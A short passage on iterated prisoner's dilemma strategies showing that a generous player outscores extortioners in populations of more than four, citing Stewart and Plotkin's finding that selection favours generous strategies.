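Population size matters in the same way when a generous player enters a population of extortioners. If the extortioners use factor 3 and the newcomer uses the generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), the newcomer earns 1.4. Each extortioner earns 2.2 against the newcomer and 1 against the others, for an average of 1 + 1.2/(N − 1). The newcomer therefore earns more than the extortioners if there are more than four players. Stewart and Plotkin also find that selection disproportionately favours generous strategies when they compete with the full range of strategies, and that under some conditions they outperform even win-stay lose-shift.
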